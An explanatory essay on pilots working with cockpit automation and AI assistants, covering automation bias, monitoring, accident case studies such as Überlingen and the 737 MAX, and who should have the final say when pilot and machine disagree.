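A pilot could speak to the machine in ordinary sentences or in fixed phrases like those crews use with controllers. Fixed phrases are harder to misunderstand but difficult to remember in an emergency. EASA is inconsistent about what should happen when noise or stress disrupts ordinary speech. It states in one passage that fixed phrases are not an alternative, but recommends switching to them in another.

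If the machine can no longer understand the pilot, it should tell the pilot rather than go silent, switch to a screen or another channel, and confirm that the new channel works. It might also switch channels when the pilot is busy on the radio. EASA suggests that the machine initially propose such a switch and let the pilot overrule it, so the pilot would at least know where to look for the next message.

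I've found no experiment that compares all these channels in an airliner emergency, so this advice rests mainly on design judgement.

### Assistants in development

Several European projects are building cockpit assistants, but their developers have described what the assistants are for in more detail than how well crews perform with them. The teams behind JARVIS, led by Collins, and DARWIN, led by Honeywell, presented their projects at EASA's AI conference in August 2025 (EASA, 2025). DARWIN's full name includes the aim of "reducing workload" with digital assistants, but EASA's announcement gives no measurements for either project. At the same event, the Lufthansa Group described its investigation of a language-model assistant for troubleshooting, again without reported results.

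FOR-DEC AI is named after a decision method that many airlines teach, in which crews gather the facts, list the options, weigh risks and benefits, decide, carry out the decision and check the result. An assistant that helps with the early steps would suit the pilots in Zhang's study, who mostly wanted information in one place. FOR-DEC AI has been described by its developer and was a finalist in a competition, but neither is evidence that crews decide better with it.

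HAIKU, another EU-funded project, has two cockpit assistants, one to support a single pilot in an emergency and one to help a crew with an unexpected diversion. *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues, 2024) describes how designers, users, AI developers and human-factors specialists review the project's designs. They work through 160 questions, then trace what information the person and the machine each have at every step. The paper reports that using this method on one of the cockpit assistants led to design changes, but it gives no figures for pilots' performance.

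Their detailed example is a control-tower assistant that suggests the order in which aircraft should use a runway. If an arriving aircraft speeds up, the assistant may move it ahead of a departure and show the controller why. In an early trial, some participants missed the arrows that marked a change of order, and some found the levels of explanation unclear. The review also examined a broken connection between the software and the screen, which would leave the controller looking at the old order. Kirwan and colleagues therefore concluded that the display must always show whether the connection is working.

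## Monitoring, trust and taking over

If a controller's display freezes on an old runway order, the controller has to notice the fault before fixing anything. A pilot who oversees automation must likewise detect that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and act, all before the aircraft is in danger.

### A failure on approach

Suppose an airliner is approaching a runway, 700 feet above the ground and flying at 140 knots, when a fault makes the autothrottle cut the engines to idle. The flaps and landing gear cause a lot of drag, so the aircraft loses about one knot every second. A stall warning will sound at 115 knots, after 25 seconds. At 107 knots the wings will stall, meaning they no longer produce enough lift. These numbers and the times in the table are illustrative but plausible for a medium-sized jet.

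| Step | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The pilot notices that the speed is low | Depends on when the pilot looks |
| Understand | The pilot rules out a gust and sees that the engines are at idle | 4 seconds |
| Decide | The pilot chooses to abandon the landing | 2 seconds |
| Act | The pilot disconnects the autothrottle and pushes the throttles forward | 1 second |
| Wait | The engines build up to full power | 7 seconds |

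Full power comes 14 seconds after the pilot notices the problem, so the pilot has to notice it within 11 seconds to have full power before the stall warning. A pilot who checks the speed every five seconds will manage this easily, but one who spends the first 15 seconds on a checklist gets full power after 29 seconds, only four knots above the stall.

A pilot who notices nothing until the warning sounds may react within a second, because crews practise this. But the engines still need seven seconds, and by then the aircraft has slowed to 107 knots with about 340 feet left. The pilot would have to lower the nose and give up some of that height to keep flying. (The real margin would be slightly better, since the aircraft slows less as power returns.)

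A Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 crashed near Amsterdam in 2009 after a faulty altimeter reading led the autothrottle to idle the engines as if the aircraft were about to touch down. None of the three pilots in the cockpit reacted to the falling speed until the stall warning. The first officer then pushed the throttles forward, but the autothrottle was still engaged and moved them back to idle. Nine of the 135 people on board died.

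Engineers who assess a new aircraft list its possible failures and may count on the pilot to deal with some of them. Neogi and colleagues warn that this may not work if the pilot has too little time, has lost track of the situation or is out of practice. Even a pilot who monitors perfectly might not be able to help with some failures. For example, they say it is unclear what a pilot could do if the system that controls the rotors of an eight-rotor air taxi failed completely.

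### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency means checking a machine too little because it usually works. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh studied complacency in 24 people who kept a target centred, managed fuel and oversaw an automated system that monitored engine gauges. The automation's reliability stayed constant for half of the participants and alternated between higher and lower for the rest. Participants with constant reliability caught about 33 percent of the faults that the automation missed, compared with about 82 percent for those with varying reliability.

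People apparently stopped monitoring the automation when it performed consistently. This is a problem for aviation, where consistent equipment is desirable. The laboratory automation also failed far more often than certified avionics do, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well pilots would detect a fault they might meet once in a career. They could well do worse than the participants did.

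Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own search for information. It leads to errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and errors of commission, in which they follow the machine when it is wrong.

In the best-known cockpit experiment on this bias, published in 1998, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues had 25 airline pilots each fly a simulator alone. Some of the automation failed without warning, for example by not carrying out a new altitude or heading. Pilots missed about 55 percent of these failures. Later, an engine fire message appeared while the other engine indications stayed normal. Every pilot who saw the message shut the engine down, and most afterwards remembered seeing a supporting indication that had not been there.

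That experiment had no group without automation, but Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick included one in a 1999 study of 80 students doing a simpler flying task. Students with an automated aid missed 41 percent of the events it failed to flag, compared with 3 percent for students who had only the gauges. When the aid gave wrong instructions, students followed them about 65 percent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted them.

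Mosier's group later tested two-pilot crews and found that they made about as many of these errors as pilots flying alone. This seems to conflict with the European finding that nothing can yet replace the cross-check between two pilots. One explanation is that both pilots trusted the same display, so neither had an independent source to check it against.

Accident reports show similar patterns. PARC/CAST (2013), a report by a joint group from the US regulator, airlines, manufacturers and pilots' unions, examined 26 airliner accidents. In more than half of them, investigators had found that the pilots were "out of the control loop", or not following the flight closely enough to take over. In about 27 percent the pilots were overconfident in the automation, and in about 12 percent they were reluctant to take control from it. In almost 60 percent, one pilot failed to check the other's entries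 or actions, more than twice the rate that trained observers recorded on ordinary flights. Investigators' hindsight probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the observers were looking for errors too.

### Following advice from AI

Newer experiments mostly test advice from AI, and few involve pilots. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. A cockpit designer can address the first cause by ensuring that rejecting a suggested diversion airport takes no more button presses than accepting it.

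Studies of the general public may overstate automation bias among professionals. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four negative studies tested experts on their normal kind of work, while many of the positive ones paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake. When experts doing familiar work did show the bias, the evidence was much weaker. Mosier's study still gives reason for caution, because its participants were airline pilots doing a simplified version of their own job.

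AI advice may have the same effect, judging by the airline pilots who picked Hanover without thinking about traffic. Zhang and Reicherts (2025), in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, discuss that experiment alongside their other work and report two further patterns. People relied on AI appropriately for easy decisions but over-relied on it much more for hard ones, where they had no good way to judge the recommendation. Over-reliance also grew with repeated use, even when each use was brief, so tiredness during a long session can't be the only cause. Both patterns suggest that pilots could over-rely on an assistant in a rare, difficult emergency after years of routine use.

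The interviewed pilots said they would not trust AI blindly, but they also rejected reviewing every recommendation. That is reasonable for a busy pilot, but the two positions are hard to combine unless recommendations are quick to verify.

According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, research does not clearly show that time pressure makes people rely more on a machine. The paper finds that the effect may depend on the task.

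### What pilots forget

Taking over also requires skill, and pilots who rarely fly by hand may lose some of it. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their instrument scanning and manual control were rusty but mostly intact. They had much more trouble with the thinking that goes with manual flying, such as keeping track of their position without a moving map, working out the next step in the route and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots who said they usually followed the flight closely while the automation flew had kept more of these mental skills.

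That result suggests that an hour of hand flying each month would not be enough, because a pilot also has to practise keeping track of the flight. A machine that navigates and then explains its output may take away some of that practice.

PARC/CAST found a manual handling error in over 60 percent of the accidents it reviewed. Almost every airline and training organisation the group interviewed was worried about declining skills, but few had direct evidence, because airlines don't usually measure them. The 60 percent figure doesn't show whether automation caused the errors, since pilots also made handling errors before autopilots were common.

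Observers' records from ordinary flights show how demanding a sudden change of plan can be. Crews abandoned only 3 percent of the approaches that had become unstable (too fast or too high, for example). When they did climb away from the runway, the aircraft exceeded a limit, such as the maximum speed for the flaps, in 98 percent of cases. The pilot in the autothrottle example would have to fly the same manoeuvre, starting slow and close to the ground.

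### Are people bad monitors?

The Fitts report, as Neogi and colleagues read it, faulted only *passive* monitoring. Someone who only watches, with nothing to do and no reason to expect a failure, will probably stop paying attention. How well people monitor therefore depends heavily on the design, though designers often say that people are bad at monitoring and conclude that a machine should do it.

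Parasuraman's work supports this reading. The group that caught 82 percent of faults was made up of the same sort of people as the group that caught 33 percent. In a second experiment, participants who had only the gauges to watch monitored them well, so complacency seems to depend on having other work to do. In 1996, Parasuraman and colleagues also found that people monitored better after briefly doing the automated task themselves.

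The observers' notes in PARC/CAST show the same idea in the cockpit. Crews who called out and confirmed every change of autopilot mode still sometimes misunderstood what the aircraft would do. Those who avoided the confusion had worked out beforehand what each selection would cause, so they were checking a prediction, which is more active than reading a display aloud. *The Contribution of Pilots to Resilience in Normal Operations. Part II*, a NASA study of crew briefings, also treats anticipation and monitoring as parts of the same work.

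Better design has limits, though. Amy Pritchett's group at Penn State University, whose work Neogi and colleagues describe, built a computer simulation of a company that delivers cookies by drone. In one simulated day, five electric drones flew a total of 30 missions, or 60 flights. One drone had a degraded battery that would eventually leave it without enough energy to finish a flight. Software agents represented the team members, and the researchers varied the number of agents, which agent did each task, which was responsible for it and what information each agent had. Whenever one agent did a task and another was responsible for it, the simulation added monitoring tasks for the responsible agent.

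The researchers compared basic, full and extended monitoring, and none of the three detected the bad battery every time without false alarms. Accuracy depended heavily on who had the relevant information and when they checked. More monitoring also gave the agents more work and more data to exchange, and when an agent became busy, it postponed the check until it was too late to matter. The paper gives no detection rates and does not define the three forms, so it is hard to say how much extended monitoring helped.

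Waiting for more flights makes a battery alarm more reliable but delays the response to a fault. Suppose a healthy drone uses an average of 12 percent of its charge per flight, with a standard deviation of 3 points because of wind and load, and one with a faulty battery averages 16 percent. An alarm set at 16 percent after one flight would catch the fault half of the time and give a false alarm after about 9 percent of a healthy drone's flights. If the operator instead checks the total after four flights, an alarm with the same false-alarm rate would catch the fault 91 percent of the time. By then, the drone would have made three more flights on a bad battery and have about 36 percent of its charge left instead of the expected 52.

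The software agents in Pritchett's simulation missed faults even though they can't get bored or complacent. Some of the difficulty people have with monitoring therefore comes from the job itself, and a machine monitor would face it too. Her group also noticed that skipping a check usually has no immediate consequences, unlike making a late delivery. Airline procedures address this by making checks compulsory, and the researchers suggest that drone and air-taxi operators may need something similar.

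### Calibrated trust

Calibrated trust means relying on a machine as much as its reliability in the situation warrants. A pilot might sensibly trust an assistant's fuel figures while doubting its judgement about a thunderstorm. Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires, but people's answers may not match what they do, so it is better to also record which of the machine's outputs they accept, reject and check.

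Even the acceptance rate can mislead. Suppose an assistant is right 90 percent of the time, and the pilot's own answers are right 80 percent of the time, whether or not the assistant is right. A pilot who accepts 90 percent of the advice at random will be right 89 percent of the time. A pilot who accepts all the correct advice and rejects all the wrong advice will be right 98 percent of the time. Both pilots have the same acceptance rate, so it doesn't show which of them is better at judging the advice.

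Researchers therefore have to include wrong advice and count responses to it separately. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public use the shape of wings and tails to judge whether ten aircraft are friendly or hostile. They answer once, see a recommendation that supposedly comes from an AI or a human analyst, and answer again. Some recommendations are wrong, so researchers can compare how readily people switch to correct and incorrect advice.

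DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried to measure pilots' trust in software during flight as part of its Air Combat Evolution programme, which developed software that can fly dogfights. In tests that began in 2021, a pilot in the back seat of an L-29 jet trainer managed a simulated battle on a screen while the software appeared to fly the aircraft. In fact, a safety pilot in the front seat was flying it by following the software's cues. Sensors recorded the back-seat pilot's physical responses and gaze. A pilot who kept glancing outside to check the manoeuvres presumably trusted the software less than one who concentrated on the battle.

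With this method, nobody has to interrupt the pilot with questions. But glances show only how much the pilot relied on the software, and researchers also need to know how reliable it was in each manoeuvre before they can call the trust calibrated. DARPA's software later flew a modified F-16 in practice dogfights against a crewed one, and the agency said that the safety pilots on board never had to switch it off during these fights. That is a good sign for the software, but it also means that the fights produced no examples of a pilot catching a dangerous error in time.

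People can come to rely on a machine more without getting better at telling its good advice from its bad. Parasuraman's experiment showed that this happens after a long run without errors. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that people also accepted AI advice more often when it came with an explanation, whether the advice was right or wrong. An airline whose surveys show pilots' growing trust in a new assistant has therefore learned little about safety.

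Asking people to decide before they see the advice is more promising. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that this and similar measures reduced over-reliance on AI, although participants tended to dislike the versions that worked best. Deciding first could suit a diversion over the ocean, where the crew has minutes to spare, but it would make no sense for a collision warning.

### Flights that pilots saved

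Experiments on automation bias are designed to catch people failing, and accident reports only cover flights that ended badly. The rescues that Neogi and colleagues cite show people succeeding. Of these rescues, 55 percent involved equipment malfunctions, and over 45 percent of those malfunctions had no set procedure.

Both figures come from PARC/CAST and are based on just 20 incidents. The report's text gives the share in which malfunctions were a threat only as "over 50%"; 55 percent would be 11 incidents. The number of crews without a procedure could be five or nine. Five would be 45.5 percent of those 11 incidents, which fits the NASA wording, but nine would be 45 percent of all 20, and the working group generally gave its percentages as shares of all the incidents.

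The 20 incidents are also an unusual selection. Authorities often investigated them because something unexpected had failed, which inflates the share with malfunctions and missing procedures. The figures are good evidence that crews can handle failures nobody planned for, but not of how often they succeed. Pilots were out of the loop in more than half of these incidents as well, so a crew can lose track of the automation and still save the flight.

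Jon Holbrook, a NASA cognitive scientist and one of Neogi's co-authors, has tried to estimate how often pilots keep flights safe. He was responding to the argument that aviation would be safer without pilots because investigators blame human error for 70 to 80 percent of accidents. In the PARC/CAST data, observers had recorded malfunctions on about a fifth of ordinary flights. Holbrook applied that share to the world's jet flights from 2007 to 2016 and got nearly 49 million pilot interventions, or 157,000 for every accident that involved human error, according to *A New Approach To Resilient Performance In Aviation Safety* in Aviation Week & Space Technology.

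The article's inputs are slightly inconsistent, because it gives a total of 266 million flights, and a fifth of that is 53 million. More importantly, many malfunctions are minor, and a crew that works through a checklist for a faulty sensor has not necessarily prevented a crash. Holbrook presents the calculation as "a thought experiment", but it usefully illustrates that accident statistics leave out nearly all of the work pilots do well.

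In November 2010 an engine on a Qantas Airbus A380 broke apart after take-off from Singapore, and the debris damaged many of the aircraft's systems. *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017) describes how the alerting system kept producing lists of actions, often repeating them, while a fuel leak pushed the aircraft further out of balance. The alerting software could not judge which items mattered in the circumstances. Eventually the crew set the lists aside, worked out which systems still worked, and planned the landing around those. Everyone on board survived. The crew had more than ninety minutes to deal with the alerts, and there happened to be five pilots in the cockpit.

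## Who has the final say when pilot and machine disagree

The crew of the damaged A380 could set aside the alerting system's lists because they were only advisory. Other machines move the controls, block some of the pilot's commands, or fly the whole aircraft. With these, who has the final say depends on what triggers the machine and what the pilot has to do to stop it.

| Arrangement | What triggers the machine | The pilot's way out | Example |
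|---|---|---|---|
| The machine advises | Another aircraft is about 35 seconds from its closest approach | Ignore the advice | TCAS, the collision-avoidance system |
| The machine acts unless vetoed | A sensor shows the nose too high for the airflow | Counter each movement, or cut power to the motor | MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX |
| The machine limits commands | The pilot asks for more than the limit allows | Switch off the computers' source of air data | Airbus envelope protection |
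| The machine takes control | The aircraft is about to hit the ground, or the pilot has stopped responding | Press a switch | The F-16's ground-collision avoidance, emergency autoland |

### Opposite orders over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev carrying 60 passengers from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were both flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths over southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was handling both planes while his colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled his visual collision alert and his main telephone line, and he kept having to turn to another screen to handle a late arrival. The sequence below comes from the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*.

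| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his order to descend |
| 22 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their TCAS descent, but the controller is busy on another frequency |
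| 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was ordering a climb, and a colleague answered that the controller was guiding them down. Five seconds before the collision, the copilot said again, "It says 'climb'." All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

By a rough calculation, the two aircraft would have passed about 1,500 feet apart if both had started level and followed their TCAS orders. The Boeing reached the required descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, about 14 seconds after the order. Holding that rate for the remaining 22 seconds would have put it about 700 feet below its starting height. A crew is expected to reach the same rate within five seconds of a TCAS order, so the Tupolev could have climbed about 800 feet.

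The Tupolev's operations manual described controllers' instructions as the most important tool and TCAS as an additional one. The Boeing's operator followed American guidance, which put TCAS first. Each crew did roughly what its training required. The official German report, the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), lists the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's descent against the TCAS order as immediate causes. It also cites contradictory rules and the staffing in Zurich as causes.

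A TCAS order should prevail because it comes only after other protections have failed, and because it is coordinated with an order to the other aircraft. A pilot who disobeys it also defeats the manoeuvre that the other crew are flying. In the Tupolev case, neither TCAS nor the controller had information about the other's order. Only the Tupolev crew had heard both, and they had less than 40 seconds to choose. International rules have since made TCAS's priority explicit, so although the pilot still moves the controls, the rules largely settle in advance which order to follow.

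### The 737 MAX and a veto that crews did not understand

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up when it was already high. Boeing added software called MCAS to counter this. MCAS used a sensor that measures the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the reading was too high while the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to lower the nose.

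Each movement could last about nine seconds. A pilot could interrupt it with a thumb switch on the control wheel, but if the high reading continued, MCAS could move the stabiliser again five seconds after the pilot released the switch. To stop MCAS altogether, the pilot had to cut power to the stabiliser motor with two switches between the seats, and then had to adjust the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

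On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta with one angle-of-attack sensor reading about 21 degrees too high. A stall warning shook the captain's controls from take-off, and the airspeed and altitude displays disagreed. Once the flaps were up, MCAS began to lower the nose. The captain countered it more than twenty times before he handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter, so the nose dropped further with each cycle. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The day before, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, with an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. They cut power to the motor MCAS was using to lower the nose and completed their flight.

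The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 knew more than the Lion Air crew, because Boeing had told airlines about the cutout switches after the Lion Air accident. On 10 March 2019 the crew used the switches, and MCAS stopped. But the aircraft was flying very fast with high engine power, and the force of the air made the manual trim wheel too hard to turn. Flight data suggest that the crew restored power to the trim motor to get the nose up. MCAS lowered the nose again, and all 157 people on board died.

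Both crews could in principle override the automation. The Lion Air crew did not know what they were overriding, and the Ethiopian crew's override left them with a badly trimmed aircraft that they could not correct by hand. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and counter an unwanted movement within a few seconds, but its simulator tests of that assumption had not reproduced the other alarms. After the accidents, according to Neogi and colleagues, regulators asked two industry committees to improve how safety analyses account for human reactions. In 2025, the industry still had no well-established guide to checking such assumptions.

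The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and shuts down if they disagree. It moves the stabiliser only once for each high reading, and never so far that the pilot cannot raise the nose with the control column.

In January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to defer a criminal fraud charge. Most of that money went to airlines. Prosecutors charged one of the pilots, Mark Forkner, but a jury acquitted him in 2022. In 2024, the US Justice Department said that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms. A new agreement in 2025, worth about $1.1 billion, let the company avoid prosecution, and the judge dismissed the case that November, although he criticized the deal. In the civil courts, Boeing accepted liability in 2021 for compensating the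 families of the Ethiopian Airlines victims. It settled most of these claims. The first verdict came in November 2025, when a Chicago jury awarded one victim's family about $28 million.

### Limits on what an Airbus pilot can command

On modern Airbus airliners, the pilot moves a sidestick and computers decide how far to move the control surfaces. In normal operation, the computers prevent the pilot from banking the aircraft beyond 67 degrees, pulling more than 2.5 g (two and a half times the force of gravity) or raising the nose to the point of a stall. This is called envelope protection, after the "envelope" of speeds, angles and loads within which the aircraft can fly safely.

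If a terrain warning sounds in cloud, a pilot whose aircraft has stall protection can pull the stick all the way back at once, and the aircraft will climb about as steeply as it can without stalling. Without this protection, the pilot has to find that limit by feel, and a frightened pilot is likely to pull too much or too little. The protection therefore helps as long as its sensors are right.

In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze in position as it climbed away from Bilbao. Because these two agreed, the flight computers rejected the third, which was correct. As the aircraft climbed, the angle at which the stall protection would act fell below the frozen reading. The computers lowered the nose, and the aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet per minute.

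The copilot pulled the stick back but could not stop the descent immediately, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet. The pilots could hold their height only by keeping the stick about halfway back. They exchanged messages with engineers on the ground, then switched off part of the air-data system, which put the computers into a mode without the faulty protection. The flight continued safely to Munich. This worked because the aircraft was high, the pilots could hold it level, and they had time to ask for help. Near the ground they might have had none of these advantages.

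Boeing's 777 and 787 have softer limits, which a pilot can exceed by pulling harder. Supporters of soft limits point to a China Airlines 747 that fell more than 30,000 feet in 1985. Its crew pulled about 5 g as they recovered, which damaged the aircraft but may have saved it. However, a gentler pull might have been enough, and envelope protection might have prevented the dive. Hard limits are better when the sensors are right and the pilot is wrong, but soft limits let a pilot who is right override faulty sensors. Airbus's protections can also shut off when the computers lose reliable data, as they did on Air France flight 447 in 2009 before its crew stalled the aircraft.

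### Taking over for a few seconds

The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS), in US service since 2014, takes control only when a crash is imminent. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain and calculates when a recovery must begin. If the pilot has not acted by then, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g, then returns control. A conscious pilot can interrupt the recovery at any point.

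In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g, which drains blood from the brain. The nose of his F-16 dropped and the aircraft accelerated past 600 knots while his instructor called on the radio for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) began to pull the aircraft up at about 8,700 feet, and it levelled out near 4,400 feet as the student was regaining consciousness.

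Asking for permission would have defeated the purpose. Consider an illustrative dive at 600 knots and 45 degrees, which loses about 716 feet every second. At a steady speed, the height lost in the pull-up is:

height lost = (v² ÷ g) × ln[(n − cos γ) ÷ (n − 1)]

Here v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity, γ is the dive angle and n is the load in g. At 5 g, the formula gives about 2,250 feet, ignoring the time needed to roll level and build up the load. If the system waited two seconds for the pilot's consent, it would have to start about 1,430 feet higher. It would then interrupt many safe low passes, and pilots would probably switch it off.

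By the early 2020s, the US Air Force had credited Auto GCAS with saving more than ten pilots. Counting a save means judging that the pilot would not have recovered, which is easy if the pilot was unconscious but harder if the pilot was disoriented.

Pilots have mostly come to accept the automatic recovery system. In 2016 Joseph Lyons, Nhut Ho and colleagues found that test pilots' trust depended on whether the system avoided needless activations, flew the recovery as a pilot would, and was shown to work in training. In a follow-up with operational pilots, published in 2017, most trusted the system, partly because they had heard that it had saved lives. They did not think an activation damaged a pilot's reputation. But some said that a display cue showing when a recovery was near might change how they flew. A pilot who treats the cue as a target could fly closer to the ground than before.

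### The King Air that landed itself

Garmin's emergency autoland keeps control for much longer. *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026) reports that it is installed in more than 2,500 aircraft, including nearly 250 retrofits. However, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one recorded activation in a real emergency.

On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air B200 left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. According to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, the cabin suddenly lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet, and the pilots put on oxygen masks. AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* explains that in such a case the Garmin equipment first brings the aircraft down to 15,000 feet, then begins the autoland sequence if the pilots do not intervene. The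 system chose an airport near Denver, broadcast "pilot incapacitation" over the radio, landed the aircraft and shut down the engines.

As of mid-October 2026, officials have not confirmed whether the pilots were incapacitated. The FAA said only that the pilot had lost communication with controllers, that the system had activated and that the agency was investigating. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US accidents, said it was collecting information to decide whether to open an investigation.

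The operator says that both pilots were alert and chose to leave the system engaged. It has an interest in defending its crew, but other evidence supports its account. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) quotes a nearby pilot who heard someone, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, report the loss of pressure. AvBrief cites a local television report that neither man needed treatment. The broadcast about incapacitation is weak evidence against the operator's account, because the system sends that message automatically. The pilots therefore most probably chose to leave the system engaged, though the evidence for this is still mainly their employer's statement.

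The operator's chief executive gave several reasons for the choice, including cloud, ice, mountains and the unknown cause of the pressure loss. He also mentioned the system's "binary (all-or-nothing) function", meaning the pilots could not take back one task, such as the radio, and leave the flying to the machine. The Air Current, a trade publication, describes a recording in which one pilot said they could talk only on the emergency frequency, and another voice replied that changing frequency would mean cancelling autoland. The tower controller treated the aircraft as having no working radio.

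Garmin had designed the system for passengers whose pilot was incapacitated. The FAA therefore accepted lower reliability than it requires of airliners' automatic landing systems, because an imperfect machine is far better than no pilot. The aircraft's flight manual limits the system's use to "emergencies resulting from pilot incapacitation", although US rules let a captain deviate from any rule to the extent an emergency requires.

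The Air Current also reports that the system cannot abandon a landing and try again, and that the flight manual supplement does not mention this. If a vehicle had driven onto the runway, the pilots would have had to recognise the danger and take over close to the ground. Leaving the system engaged was defensible in cloud and ice over mountains, but less so as the aircraft approached the runway, and one successful landing cannot show whether it was safer than taking over.

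### Must a human always be able to override?

Pilots' unions insist that people keep full control. The argument for a permanent override has five premises:

1. Machines will sometimes be wrong in ways their designers did not foresee.
2. A person on the flight will be able to recognise the mistake and do better.
3. That person will have enough time to act.
4. That person will want the flight to end safely.
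5. Nobody should have to answer for a flight that they cannot control.

The frozen sensors over Bilbao support the first two premises. The table tests all five against three harder cases.

| Premise | Unconscious pilot | Hostile pilot | Manoeuvre too fast for a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can be wrong | True, but nobody is there to correct them | True, and a lock would stop honest pilots correcting them too | True |
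| A person can do better | False, if the pilot is alone | False, unless someone else can intervene | Usually false in those few seconds |
| There is time | Irrelevant | Only if a colleague notices early | False |
| The person wants safety | True, but no help | False | True |
| Control should match responsibility | The pilot should not answer for the landing | The pilot answers for the attempt, and others need protection | The pilot should not answer for failing to react |

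An unconscious pilot is the easiest case. In 2024, according to AIN's *NTSB* (2026), a passenger landed a King Air C90A after its pilot suffered a fatal cardiac arrest. A machine that needed that pilot's permission to start would have been useless, so the machine must be able to start without consent. The case gives no reason to remove the pilot's off switch, since it would have done no harm if nobody pressed it.

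A half-conscious pilot is a harder case, because a pilot short of oxygen might cancel the landing. Roelen and colleagues cite the international aviation body's description of a pilot who is "obstinate, while physically able and vocally responsive". After a cancellation, the machine could prompt the pilot for a simple confirmation and resume the landing if none came. But a confused pilot may still answer correctly, and a fit pilot handling an emergency doesn't want to be tested.

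In March 2015, the copilot of Germanwings flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and set the autopilot to descend into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The terrain-warning system sounded, but it could not move the controls. A system that could pull the aircraft up, and that the pilot could not switch off, might have prevented the crash.

That machine would also be aboard every other flight. Suppose that one flight in 50 million had a hostile pilot whom the lock would stop. Assuming equal loss of life in each case, the lock would save lives overall only if it caused fewer than one fatal false activation in 50 million flights. A wrong map, a frozen sensor or an attacker who reached the software could cause one. One alternative is to let a second person, in the cockpit or on the ground, release the lock. This protects against one hostile pilot, but someone on the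 ground needs a radio link that an attacker might block or imitate.

Auto GCAS is the clearest case for letting a machine act without the pilot's permission, though the pilot can still interrupt it. The override is useful when the terrain map is wrong and the pilot can see that the way ahead is clear. But it is a weak reason to hold the pilot responsible for a bad recovery, since few people could judge a recovery in two seconds.

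The argument therefore supports only a narrower conclusion, that a fit and well-intentioned person should have a way to stop the machine that works in the conditions where they would need it. The machine may still act first when there is no time to ask. A hostile pilot is an exception, but at present a machine that no one can stop seems more dangerous than the hostile pilots it would guard against.

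### Handing over control

An override is also a transfer of control, and pilots already have a good routine for that. About a minute before the collision at Überlingen, the Boeing's copilot wanted to go to the lavatory and handed control to the captain. The BFU report records that the captain confirmed the handover one second later. When TCAS commanded a descent, it was clear that the captain should fly it.

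A good transfer between a pilot and a machine needs the same clear signal, including who is giving up which task, why, and the aircraft's condition. A pilot who heard a tone and the word "disconnected" would know to take the controls, but not that the stabiliser was far out of position.

The receiver then has to accept the task. Touching a control is not always enough to take over. When the first officer near Amsterdam pushed the throttles forward, the autothrottle was still engaged and pulled them back. A machine should either treat such an input as a takeover and release the control, or make it obvious that it has not released it. Until the receiver accepts, whoever has the task should keep it if they can.

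Whoever takes over must also have enough time to understand the situation before acting. A pilot in the seat may need a few seconds to take over a steady climb, while one asleep in a bunk may need many minutes. If the machine can predict that it will reach a limit, it should offer the task before it gets there.

If nobody accepts, as when a lone pilot has collapsed in cruise, the aircraft needs a safe default. Garmin's sequence has the right structure because it descends to breathable air, gives the pilots time to intervene, and lands if they don't. In the King Air, however, two alert pilots probably chose to let the sequence continue. A button marked "continue, crew alert" could have kept the automatic landing, corrected the broadcast and given them back the radio.

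## Testing whether a mixed team is safe

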